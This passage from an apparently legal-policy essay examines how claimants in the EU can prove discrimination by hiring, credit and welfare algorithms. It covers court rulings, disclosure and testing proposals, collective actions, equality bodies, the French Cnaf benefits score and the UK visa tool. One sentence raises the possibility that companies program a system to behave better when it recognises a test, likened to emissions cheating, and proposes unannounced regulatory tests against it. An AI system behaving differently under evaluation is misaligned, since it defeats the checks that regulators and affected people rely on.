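Unlike the women at Danfoss, who had their union's figures, Patrick Kelly had no figures when University College Dublin refused him a place on a master's course. He believed he was better qualified than at least one woman the university had admitted, and he wanted to see the other candidates' files. In *Kelly* (2011), the Court held that the rules on the burden of proof gave him no right to them. It added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the equality directive, and left it to national judges to prevent that.

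Galina Meister, a software engineer born in Russia, applied twice to the German company Speech Design. The company didn't dispute that she had the qualifications it had advertised for, but it rejected her both times without an interview and wouldn't say whether it had hired anybody else. In *Meister* (2012), the Court again found no right to the information. But it said a complete refusal to give information could be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination, together with her qualifications and the lack of interviews.

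The Court repeated the point in *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in a Roma district. The Bulgarian equality body had asked the company for evidence that residents were tampering with the meters, and the company had replied that the tampering was common knowledge.

Even after the Court of Justice's ruling in *Meister*, Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013 because she had not put forward enough facts to suggest discrimination. Grozdanovski argues that the Court of Justice assumes a reasonably alert person can notice unfair treatment, for example from a recruiter's attitude, which an applicant rejected by software never sees.

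Under these two rulings, the rejected woman can't demand the other 9,999 results. If the employer ignores her questions, she can point to its silence, but this is weak evidence. Suppose half of all hiring tools disadvantage women, and 80% of the employers using such tools refuse to give figures. Suppose 60% of the other employers also refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets or avoid work. A refusal then raises the probability that a tool disadvantages women from 50% to only 57%.

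The case for making secrecy count should therefore rest mainly on the reason in *Danfoss*, that a right has little value if nobody can enforce it. What secrecy reveals about the employer is too weak to be the main reason.

### Claimants who cannot get the statistics

In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court relaxed the requirement for figures by letting claimants rely on general labour market statistics when they can't get figures on the people a rule affects, or can get them only with difficulty. Austrian law let universities keep researchers on fixed-term contracts for up to six years if they worked full-time and eight if they worked part-time. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan, who had worked at the Medical University of Vienna for nearly 12 years, argued that the longer limit disadvantaged women because more women than men work part-time.

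This ruling would let the rejected applicant rely on national figures about career breaks if the employer admitted that its tool penalises such breaks.

Schuch-Ghannadan knew the rule but lacked the figures, while the women at Danfoss had figures but didn't know the rule that set their pay. Someone rejected by a secret tool without explanation usually has neither, so she has to rely on *Meister*.

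Parviainen suggests that if an employer has broken its duty to inform applicants under the GDPR or the AI Act, a court could demand less evidence from the claimant, and that a complete failure to inform could be enough to shift the burden of proof. This seems fair, since an employer can easily avoid it by obeying the law. But it wouldn't help the many people who receive a short, lawful explanation that leaves out the important criterion.

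Her other suggestion is for tools built on large language models, which even their deployers may be unable to explain. The burden could shift if an applicant with a protected characteristic meets the advertised criteria but is unsuccessful, and a similar test application without signs of that characteristic does better. A single test is unreliable because these models can give different answers to the same CV. If a model passes a CV half the time whatever name is on it, then after a woman is rejected, one retest under a man's name will wrongly suggest discrimination half the time.

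National courts have occasionally been bolder. In GALOP II, a Dutch tribunal held the government's secrecy against it, and a court in Bologna held Deliveroo's failure to explain its calculations against the company.

### Software that nobody can explain or has checked

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice considered automated checks on airline passengers. The EU directive behind the checks lets authorities compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention and review. It also reasoned that when nobody can find out why a program picked a passenger, that passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy, particularly if she wants to argue that the result was discriminatory.

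The Court therefore required that a judge be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

This ruling doesn't ban self-learning software from hiring, because no comparable law requires employers to fix their criteria in advance. But the right to an effective remedy comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which national judges must also respect when they apply the equality directives. A judge who accepted the Court's reasoning could let an employer use a tool that nobody can explain, but make the employer bear the consequences of that choice in court.

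The British case *Bridges* (2020) requires a public body to look for bias before anyone has proved it. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for scanning the faces of crowds in Cardiff and comparing them with lists of wanted people. As Grozdanovski notes, the Court of Appeal had scientific evidence that facial recognition can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often, but no concrete evidence that this system did.

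Bridges didn't need the burden of proof to move, because British public authorities have a legal duty to consider how to eliminate discrimination. The judges held that the police force had breached this duty by never trying to find out, directly or through independent testing, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said it did not relieve the police of their duty. The force also relied on officers to check the matches, but the judges replied that people make mistakes too.

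One of the system's privacy safeguards made testing harder. It almost immediately deleted the faces of people it didn't match, so nobody could work out what share of the Black or white people it scanned were wrongly flagged.

The duty applied in *Bridges* is easier on the defendant than a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority can meet it by making a serious inquiry. It also gives the claimant less, since the court did not find that the software discriminated. The duty doesn't bind ordinary private employers. If it did, the invented employer would have had to compare its pass rates for men and women, which it could do in an afternoon. According to the European Commission, 23 EU member states have some form of equality duty, but these duties often lack effective enforcement, and officials frequently don't know about them.

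### Why the existing rule helps less than it promises

Three quarters of the 11 equality bodies that answered the European Commission's questions, and 14 member states, reported significant obstacles to applying the shift in the burden of proof. They mainly blamed courts and lawyers for not knowing or not understanding the rule. For example, a judge who asks a claimant to prove that a gap in pass rates is due to sex has not applied the shift.

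These are the opinions of institutions, not a count of cases that judges decided wrongly, and equality bodies have an interest in a rule that favours claimants. But governments have less reason to complain about their own courts, and about half of them did. Only two member states had taken any measures in response, while most of the equality bodies had taken steps such as training judges or issuing guidance.

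Better training would help claimants who have good evidence but face a judge who misapplies the rule. It would do little for the rejected applicant, who can't yet establish the initial facts. Only Austria told the Commission that it has rules that make algorithmic discrimination easier for victims to prove or reduce the technical burden on them. Elsewhere, claimants have to rely on the general rule, as limited by the Court's rulings.

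### Rights to information and penalties for refusing

The most direct solution is to reverse *Kelly* and *Meister*. Grozdanovski would like legislation or case law to give claimants a right to the information they need to start a case. Before the AI Act, he notes, some scholars proposed creating such a right by reading the GDPR's rules on automated decisions together with the equality directives. He now prefers the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, but if a claimant must first prove that a decision significantly affected her rights, she again needs information she may not have. Grozdanovski also considers a looser reading, under which the use of a high-risk system would be enough to entitle her to an explanation. That reading seems preferable for hiring, where losing the chance of a job is clearly significant whether or not the tool discriminated.

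Germany's equality body has proposed a statutory right to information from the defendant and a lower threshold for proving disadvantage. Britain had a similar way to get information until April 2014. People who suspected discrimination could send the other side a standard form with questions, and a court could draw conclusions if the answers were evasive or took longer than eight weeks. The government abolished this statutory procedure to reduce the burden on business. People can still ask questions informally, and a tribunal may still take a refusal into account.

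With such a right, the rejected applicant could ask what share of men and what share of women the tool had passed. An honest answer of 30% of men and 20% of women would give her the same kind of evidence the women at Danfoss had.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a stronger version for AI, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the vendor or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. The claimant would first have had to ask the defendant for the evidence and then show the court enough to make her claim plausible. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Another presumption would have treated a proven fault as the cause of what the software did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

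Discrimination claimants probably lost less than it seems. Grozdanovski thought that an explanation under the AI Act could have given them the facts they needed to get an order. Xenidis was more doubtful, because the proposal ruled out blanket requests and required a plausible claim at the outset, which is hard for a victim of hidden discrimination to provide. Xenidis also questioned whether presumptions designed for fault-based claims suited discrimination law, where claimants don't have to prove fault.

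Similar rules did become law for defective products. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

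The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A person will therefore have a stronger right to the company's evidence if a faulty program destroys their photos than if it denies them a job.

The same structure would suit discrimination cases. Refusing to answer a letter is weak evidence of bias, because many fair employers refuse too. Disobeying a court order would be stronger evidence if employers with biased tools were more likely to do it. If 50% of them disobeyed, but only 5% of other employers did, disobedience would raise the probability of bias from 50% to 91%. A court would therefore respond to secrecy by first ordering the deployer to produce results for each group, and would shift the burden of proof on discrimination only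 if the deployer refused. The three-step access test proposed for American courts could help judges decide what else to order.

### A right to test the tool

Stewart proposes that claimants generate the evidence themselves, before any lawsuit. Within 30 days of a bad decision, a person could ask for access to a separate test version of the system, change details of her application and see how her score changed. She would see scores and rankings, but not the model or its training data. The deployer would have to test the version that made the decision, so it could not dismiss an unwelcome result by saying it had since updated the tool. If it had not kept that version, a court could hold that against the deployer.

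Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old applicant whose score of 0.42 is below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises it to 0.71. Under Stewart's rules, turning a rejection into a pass in this way would give her grounds for appeal. So would a move of more than 15 percentile points, or more than 5 for an applicant close to the pass mark, or a consistent pattern across at least three changes. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

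This could give the rejected woman the missing criterion, her career break. Without it, her score would rise from 55 to 63, above the pass mark of 60. She could then use national statistics, as *Schuch-Ghannadan* allows.

Stewart's automatic grounds for appeal work less well for proxies than for names or dates. They work best for changes that should not affect a fair assessment, such as writing a name differently. With a proxy such as a career break, the employer will say that the difference is legitimate, and a judge would still have to decide whether it is.

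The proposal limits each person to 50 tests so that nobody can map the whole system. Standard tests for protected characteristics would use 10 to 15 of these. But an applicant would need 55 tests to remove each of ten features on its own and in every pair.

Random variation is a more serious problem. If a language model's ranking of the same CV varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 percentile points, more than a third of repeat tests on applicants near the pass mark would differ by over 5 points even if nothing had changed. Stewart's thresholds are adjustable, and the tests should use averages of several runs.

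Companies could also program a system to behave better when it recognises a test, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart would let regulators run unannounced tests and punish companies whose systems treat tests differently from real applications. Many applicants would need help to choose and interpret their tests, so Stewart also suggests publicly funded testing services. Professional testers already do most of this kind of work in American housing cases.

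### Proving a negative and the cost of trying

Deployers can reasonably object that they may be unable to prove they didn't discriminate. Parviainen accepts that an employer that can't explain its model may be unable to rebut the presumption of discrimination, and concludes that employers should use only systems they can explain.

This may concede too much, because an employer can often defend itself with results, without explaining how the tool works. If the tool passes 25% of men and 25% of women, the employer has a good answer to a claim based on a gap in pass rates. To answer a claim that the model reacts to sex directly, the employer could rerun all 10,000 applications with the names and other signs of sex changed. An outsider can't do this, but the deployer only has to run the software again.

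The objection is much stronger when the claim concerns ethnicity, because the GDPR generally forbids employers to collect the data they would need for their defence. The AI Act lets vendors use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. If lawmakers strengthen the presumption, they should also give deployers a safe way to check for bias, perhaps through an independent body that holds the data.

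It is also stronger for small firms. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to a company, and its tool passes six of each. The pass rates are equal, but with so few applicants the company can't statistically rule out an underlying gap of up to 28 percentage points in either direction. A court that demanded certainty would punish the company for being small. It would be fairer to accept results that the vendor has pooled across similar customers, provided the vendor also shows each customer's results separately, so that the average doesn't hide one large employer's gap.

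Stewart estimates the cost of testing from existing procedures. Americans dispute their credit records at a rate of about 4% a year, and organisations receive two to five GDPR access requests a year for every 1,000 people whose data they hold. At those rates, the invented employer's 10,000 applicants would make between 20 and 400 requests, costing at most €20,000 at €50 each, the top of Stewart's range for a GDPR request. Rejected applicants may well ask more often, and the figure leaves out the cost of building the test system. A vendor could spread that cost over all its customers, but a company that wrote its own tool could not.

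An easier presumption would also attract groundless claims. All 4,000 women whom the invented employer's tool rejected could complain, though 3,750 of them would have failed with a fair tool too. Grozdanovski has a similar worry about requests for explanations, which could be endless if a bad reputation alone justified them, since almost every AI system has made mistakes. But a deployer could answer thousands of complaints about group results with a single table, and if the table showed no gap, most of them would end. The low reporting rates in the EU surveys also make a flood of claims unlikely.

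The presumption could still turn into strict liability, making deployers pay whether or not they had discriminated. This would happen if judges shifted the burden because of secrecy and then accepted only a full explanation of the model as rebuttal, even when nobody could provide one. The opposite mistake would be to excuse a deployer that showed the software had developed the bias on its own. Claimants would then lose in exactly the cases where the software relied on a proxy that nobody had noticed.

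Compensation is also difficult to decide because nobody can say which of the 4,000 rejected women lost the 250 places. The Court of Justice faced a smaller version of this problem in *Draehmpaehl* (1997), when a man had answered a job advert addressed to women. It let member states limit compensation to three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, but not cap the total for all applicants together. If the job paid €3,000 a month and all 4,000 women received the three-month maximum, the employer would owe €36 million. The Court also required the employer to prove that an applicant would not have got the job anyway, because the employer has all the applications.

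## Can groups and public bodies sue where individuals do not?

Making discrimination easier to prove helps only if somebody sues, and most victims don't even report what happened. Many would lose money by going to court. Collective redress spreads the cost by letting many people, or an organisation acting for them, bring one case. It also suits claims about software, because a gap between groups shows up only when somebody combines many results.

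### One claimant or 500

Suppose a lender's scoring tool raises the price of loans for 500 customers from an ethnic minority, and each of them loses €2,000. An expert charges €60,000 to prove it, and the lender spends the same on its defence. The loser pays both sides' costs, as is common in Europe.

| People who claim | Total claimed | Expert's fee per person | Chance of winning needed to break even |
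|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,000 | €60,000 | 98% |
| 50 | €100,000 | €1,200 | 55% |
| 500 | €1 million | €120 | 11% |

A customer who sues alone can win €2,000 or lose €120,000, so suing makes financial sense only if she is almost certain to win. The expert's fee is no lower for her, because even a single claimant has to show how the tool treats the whole group.

The middle row shows the result if one customer in ten takes part, close to the highest reporting rate in the EU surveys. Participation in an opt-in action, like the age claim against Workday, could easily be no higher, whereas an opt-out action would include all 500 customers, even those who never suspected discrimination. But an opt-out action also binds people who never heard of it, so if the organisers run it badly and lose, all 500 lose their claims. Since 2020 Dutch law has generally combined the two, with opt-out for people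 living in the Netherlands and opt-in for people abroad.

Damages are easy to divide here because each customer's loss is known. In the hypothetical employer's case, individual losses are not known, but a court could still order the employer to fix or drop the tool without identifying the women who lost places.

### Cases without a victim

In an action in the public interest, or *actio popularis*, an organisation sues in its own name without representing a particular victim. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with such a case in *Feryn* (2008). Belgium's equality body had sued a firm that fitted garage doors after its director said publicly that it would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. No rejected applicant had come forward.

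The Court held that the statement was itself direct discrimination, since it was likely to put people off applying. It also shifted the burden of proof, so the firm had to show that it did not in fact hire that way. Even without a victim, penalties had to be effective and dissuasive. The Court suggested a published finding, an order to stop, or damages for the organisation that had sued.

In *Accept* (2013), a gay rights organisation complained to Romania's equality body after a football boss said he would never hire a gay player. The body only issued a warning, partly because Romanian law ruled out fines after six months. The EU Court of Justice said that a purely symbolic penalty would not satisfy EU law. It also held that the club could not escape the presumption of discrimination merely because the man had no legal power to hire anyone. But the club could rebut the presumption by distancing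 itself from the remark and pointing to a fair recruitment policy, without having to prove that it had employed gay players.

Under these rulings, an organisation can sue without a victim but still needs evidence. Both organisations relied on a public statement, and software produces no such statements. The unions in Bologna didn't need one because they knew how Deliveroo's ranking worked. A published audit like those in New York could also provide the evidence. If an employer had to post pass rates of 30% for one group and 20% for another, an equality body could use those figures to start a claim of indirect discrimination, without waiting for an applicant to read them.

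EU law lets member states allow such lawsuits but doesn't require them to. In the United States, an organisation normally has to show that the defendant harmed it or its members. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue a real estate company whose false information had disrupted the group's counselling work. In 2024 the Court held, in a case about an abortion drug, that a group can't create a right to sue merely by spending money on research and campaigning against the defendant's actions. Groups that audit hiring software from outside would probably face the same objection, although their individual testers might sometimes be able to sue.

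### Why the EU's consumer class action leaves discrimination out

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. They can seek an order to stop the unlawful practice, compensation, or both. However, the directive covers only breaches of the laws listed in its annex, which include the GDPR and the AI Act but not the equality directives.

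A consumer group can sue a lender for failing to explain a score, but it can't use this directive to sue the lender under the equality directives for scoring an ethnic minority lower. The directive's legal basis probably explains part of this gap. It was designed as consumer protection and rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, which the treaties don't allow the EU to use for the rights of employees. Laws against racial discrimination normally need the agreement of every government.

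Borrowers have two possible ways round this. A group could argue that discriminatory scoring breaches the GDPR's fairness rule. It could also rely on the EU's revised consumer credit rules, due to apply from November 2026, which forbid lenders to discriminate on any ground in the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The older credit directive is on the list, so its replacement should be covered too, though no court seems to have tested this. Neither route is open to job applicants, because they are not consumers, and neither is usually open to benefit claimants, because a welfare office is not a business.

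Article 80 of the GDPR is wider, since it applies to anyone whose data an organisation processes. A person can authorise a non-profit group to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf. Uber's largest fine began with a human rights association's complaint on behalf of drivers. Member states may also let groups act without anyone's authorisation, and in 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer federation could sue Facebook's owner without identifying any affected user. But member states don't have to allow this, and groups acting without authorisation can't claim compensation. Cases under Article 80 also lead to findings about data, so they have the same drawbacks for discrimination claims as other privacy cases.

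### What national law offers

Whether groups can sue over discrimination depends on national rules. The European Commission found that 20 of the 27 member states allow class actions or public-interest actions in discrimination cases. Public-interest actions exist in 14 states, but at least five of these use them very rarely or not at all.

The national rules also contain exceptions that matter for hiring software. Sweden doesn't allow class actions in employment law. Romania doesn't allow associations or trade unions to bring class actions, which excludes the organisations most likely to have the money and the members' data. The Commission calls collective redress one of the least used ways of enforcing equality law and says member states should make it easier to use, but has not proposed requiring them to do so.

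### What equality bodies can now do

The EU has instead strengthened equality bodies through two directives, adopted in 2024, that set minimum standards for their independence, resources and powers. Member states had to write the directives into national law by 19 June 2026, according to ENIL, a European network of disabled people's organisations. In July the European Commission (2026) opened a case against Estonia for failing to report how it had implemented one of them.

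Until then, EU law required equality bodies only for sex and for racial or ethnic origin. Their remit now includes discrimination at work based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. They must be able to investigate, offer mediation, and issue either binding decisions or non-binding opinions, as each state chooses. Directive 2024/1499 also requires states to give them effective access to the documents they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. This may be their most useful power in cases about software. An equality body could ask the invented employer for its 10,000 results by sex before anyone had sued. The Court of Justice denied Patrick Kelly and Galina Meister a right to demand such information in their own cases.

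The litigation powers are weaker than they look. Each state must give its equality body at least one of three rights:

- to sue on behalf of one or more victims
- to join a case in support of victims
- to sue in its own name in the public interest

A state complies with the directive even if it gives its equality body only the right to join a case, but that body could then do nothing for the 4,000 women at the hypothetical employer unless one of them sued. A body with the right to sue on behalf of victims would still have to find a willing one. Only the third option, the right to sue in its own name, would let it act as the Belgian body did in *Feryn*.

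Joining other people's cases can still achieve something. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, made about 800 submissions to French courts over six years, across all its fields of work (*Claire Hédon, Défenseure des droits 2020-2026*, 2026). That is roughly 130 a year, many more cases than most small charities could fund. The body did not risk having to pay the other side's costs, but it depended on someone else to start each case.

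### Documents under the AI Act

Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights another way to get evidence. They can request any documentation the Act requires on a high-risk system if they need it for their work. The request goes to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, rather than directly to the vendor. If the documents don't show whether somebody has broken the law, they can ask that authority to arrange a technical test of the system.

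Testing a tool may be more useful than reading its paperwork. An equality body could ask the regulator to run the hypothetical employer's tool on the same CVs with and without career breaks, which no outsider can do reliably. But the regulator organises the test, and an equality body without technical staff would struggle to say what the test should look for.

By July 2026, 21 member states had told the Commission that some or all of their equality bodies would have these powers. Notifying the Commission does not mean a state is ready, since few equality bodies have the expertise yet. Belgium, Finland and Portugal are taking part in an EU-funded project to build this expertise.

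There is also little documentation to request yet, because the duties to document hiring, credit and welfare systems don't apply until December 2027 and won't cover most older tools. An equality body that wants to investigate a hiring tool in 2027 will have to rely on its own investigative powers.

### The French family-benefits score

In a pending French case, organisations are challenging a benefits-scoring algorithm without an individual claimant. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) explains that Cnaf, the national fund that pays family and housing benefits, has given every recipient a score between zero and one since 2010 to choose whom to check. It calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of over 32 million people. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), having a low income, being unemployed or receiving disability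 benefits raises the score.

La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained some versions of the code in 2023. The following year, 15 organisations asked Cnaf to abolish the system and treated its silence as a refusal. In October 2024 they asked the French Council of State to annul that refusal, and no individual has had to come forward and say that the score led officials to visit her. Ten more groups, including large trade unions, have since joined the case, and the French equality body has told the court that it considers the system discriminatory.

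The best evidence came from Cnaf's own statisticians, who compared all recipients with the 5% of households that had the highest scores in 2024. They found that people on minimum income, housing aid or an allowance for disabled children, among others, were over-represented in the high-scoring group. Some of the claimant groups had a copy of the analysis because they have seats on Cnaf's ethics committee, something private employers rarely offer their critics.

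Cnaf says the study is neither reliable nor significant. La Quadrature du Net replies in its *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, that the study covers every recipient and so has no sampling error. The brief also compares the study with the number of checks. In 2021 high scores led to checks on 254,158 households, about 1.9% of the 13.66 million that received benefits, so nearly all of those households should have been in the top 5% of scores. A group could be over-represented in that 5% and not among the 1.9%, but this seems unlikely because the factors that push a household into the top 5% ought to count for even more at the very top.

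Cnaf's more serious defence is that any system for finding overpayments will pick low-income households more often. It adds that choosing people at random, or by the size of their benefits, would also affect some groups more than others. This defence might succeed in most EU countries, but French law bans discrimination based on economic vulnerability, so the organisations treat Cnaf's explanation as an admission. The court would then have to decide whether the score finds errors well enough to justify the burden on poor households, and whether another method would do nearly as well.

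They also argue that the score discriminates directly. Cnaf says it needs information such as household type to calculate what people are owed. The organisations accept this but object to using the same information to decide whom to investigate. That distinction seems right, because entitlement rules give each family what the law provides, whereas the score exposes some families to more suspicion than others. A brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers, goes further and calls the targeting of single-parent families direct sex discrimination. That is harder to argue, since some single parents are men.

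The two sides disagree about whether the score is an automated decision under the GDPR. Cnaf says the real decision is to open a check and that its inspectors don't see the scores. But their lists are sorted by score, and inspectors check almost all files in the top 1%, according to ethics committee minutes quoted by La Quadrature du Net. This looks a lot like SCHUFA, where banks nearly always followed a low score.

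In January 2026, while the case was pending, Cnaf replaced the model and published the code of the new one, which it says leaves out the most sensitive variables. The organisations answer that the internal study had also covered the new model and found the same groups over-represented, which is what we'd expect if the remaining variables act as proxies. The change would have helped Cnaf against a claim about one past decision, because it could have argued that the old model no longer mattered. But the organisations are challenging the system itself, so they have asked the judges, as a fallback, to assess it as it stands on the day of the ruling, which a 2021 decision of the same court allows.

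The organisations expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the court had apparently not ruled by early December. The case already seems to worry the people who run such systems. Minutes published by Cnaf (2025) describe a high risk of lawsuits over targeting models across Europe, and discuss random selection or very rigorous justification as the alternatives.

### The British visa tool

In the United Kingdom, a legal challenge by organisations has already ended the use of one tool, though no judge ruled on it. From 2015 the Home Office, the interior ministry, used software to sort visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. It kept a secret list of nationalities that counted against an applicant. Officials checked red applications more closely and refused more of them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that this created a loop, because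 refusals helped put a nationality on the list and being on the list led to more refusals.

The charity brought the case with Foxglove, a group that litigates over technology. The case suited an organisation because the applicants were abroad, didn't know that software had graded them, and had mostly moved on by the time anyone could have told them. British equality law counts nationality as part of race. The EU's racial equality directive doesn't, and it also excludes immigration rules, so the same claim would have been much weaker in an EU country whose law went no further than the directive.

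In August 2020, before a hearing, the Home Office stopped using the tool and promised to redesign it, but did not admit that it had broken the law. It took the charity only months to get what it had asked for. But no court found discrimination, so the next claimant had no such finding to cite, and refused applicants apparently got nothing. Like the coalition that ended SyRI, the charity was suing a government, and a company might have fought the case for longer.

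### Money and penalties

Collective cases still need funding. Commercial funders will back a claim in return for a share of the winnings. If a funder paid the costs of the 500 borrowers and took a quarter of their €1 million, each would still receive €1,500. A public-interest action that asks only for a change to the tool would best fit the invented employer, but it has no winnings to share, so it needs charitable or public money. The Commission mentions EU grants as a way to help civil society groups plan such lawsuits. Equality bodies could bring them instead, but the directives require governments to give these bodies the "necessary" resources without setting an amount, and governments short of money will read that word narrowly.

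Weak penalties are another problem. In the Commission's survey, 12 of 17 civil society organisations thought national penalties for discrimination were not very effective or not effective at all, while 21 governments considered their own systems effective or relatively effective. The civil society groups seem closer to the truth, because some governments based their view only on the fact that penalties existed. A study for the Commission found a shortage of penalties for discrimination, including by software, against large groups of people who can't be identified. Only Latvia, Portugal and Spain told the Commission that they needed to adapt their penalties to algorithms.

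The amount matters less if the court can also change the system. The study points to structural injunctions, which order an organisation to reform and not just to stop one act. For the invented employer, a judge could require a report comparing men's and women's pass rates every six months, with a penalty payment for each one missed. Few countries provide for effective enforcement of this kind, and courts almost never require the organisation to report back.

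Settlements can leave the system in place. Suppose the lender offers the 500 borrowers €600,000 and keeps using the tool. Each would get €1,200 now and avoid the risk of losing, so many would sensibly accept. The lender would keep €400,000 of the overcharge, before legal costs, and could go on overcharging new customers, who have no say in the deal. American judges must approve class settlements, and courts in EU countries must check compensation settlements under the Representative Actions Directive, but they mainly consider whether the deal is fair to the people in the group.

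An equality body or a charity suing in its own name has less reason than an individual to settle for money, and can insist on a change to the tool, as the claimants against SafeRent did when they settled. But it may have other reasons to settle, because a small organisation can't afford to lose and a quick promise of a redesign is easier to announce to its supporters than another three years in court.
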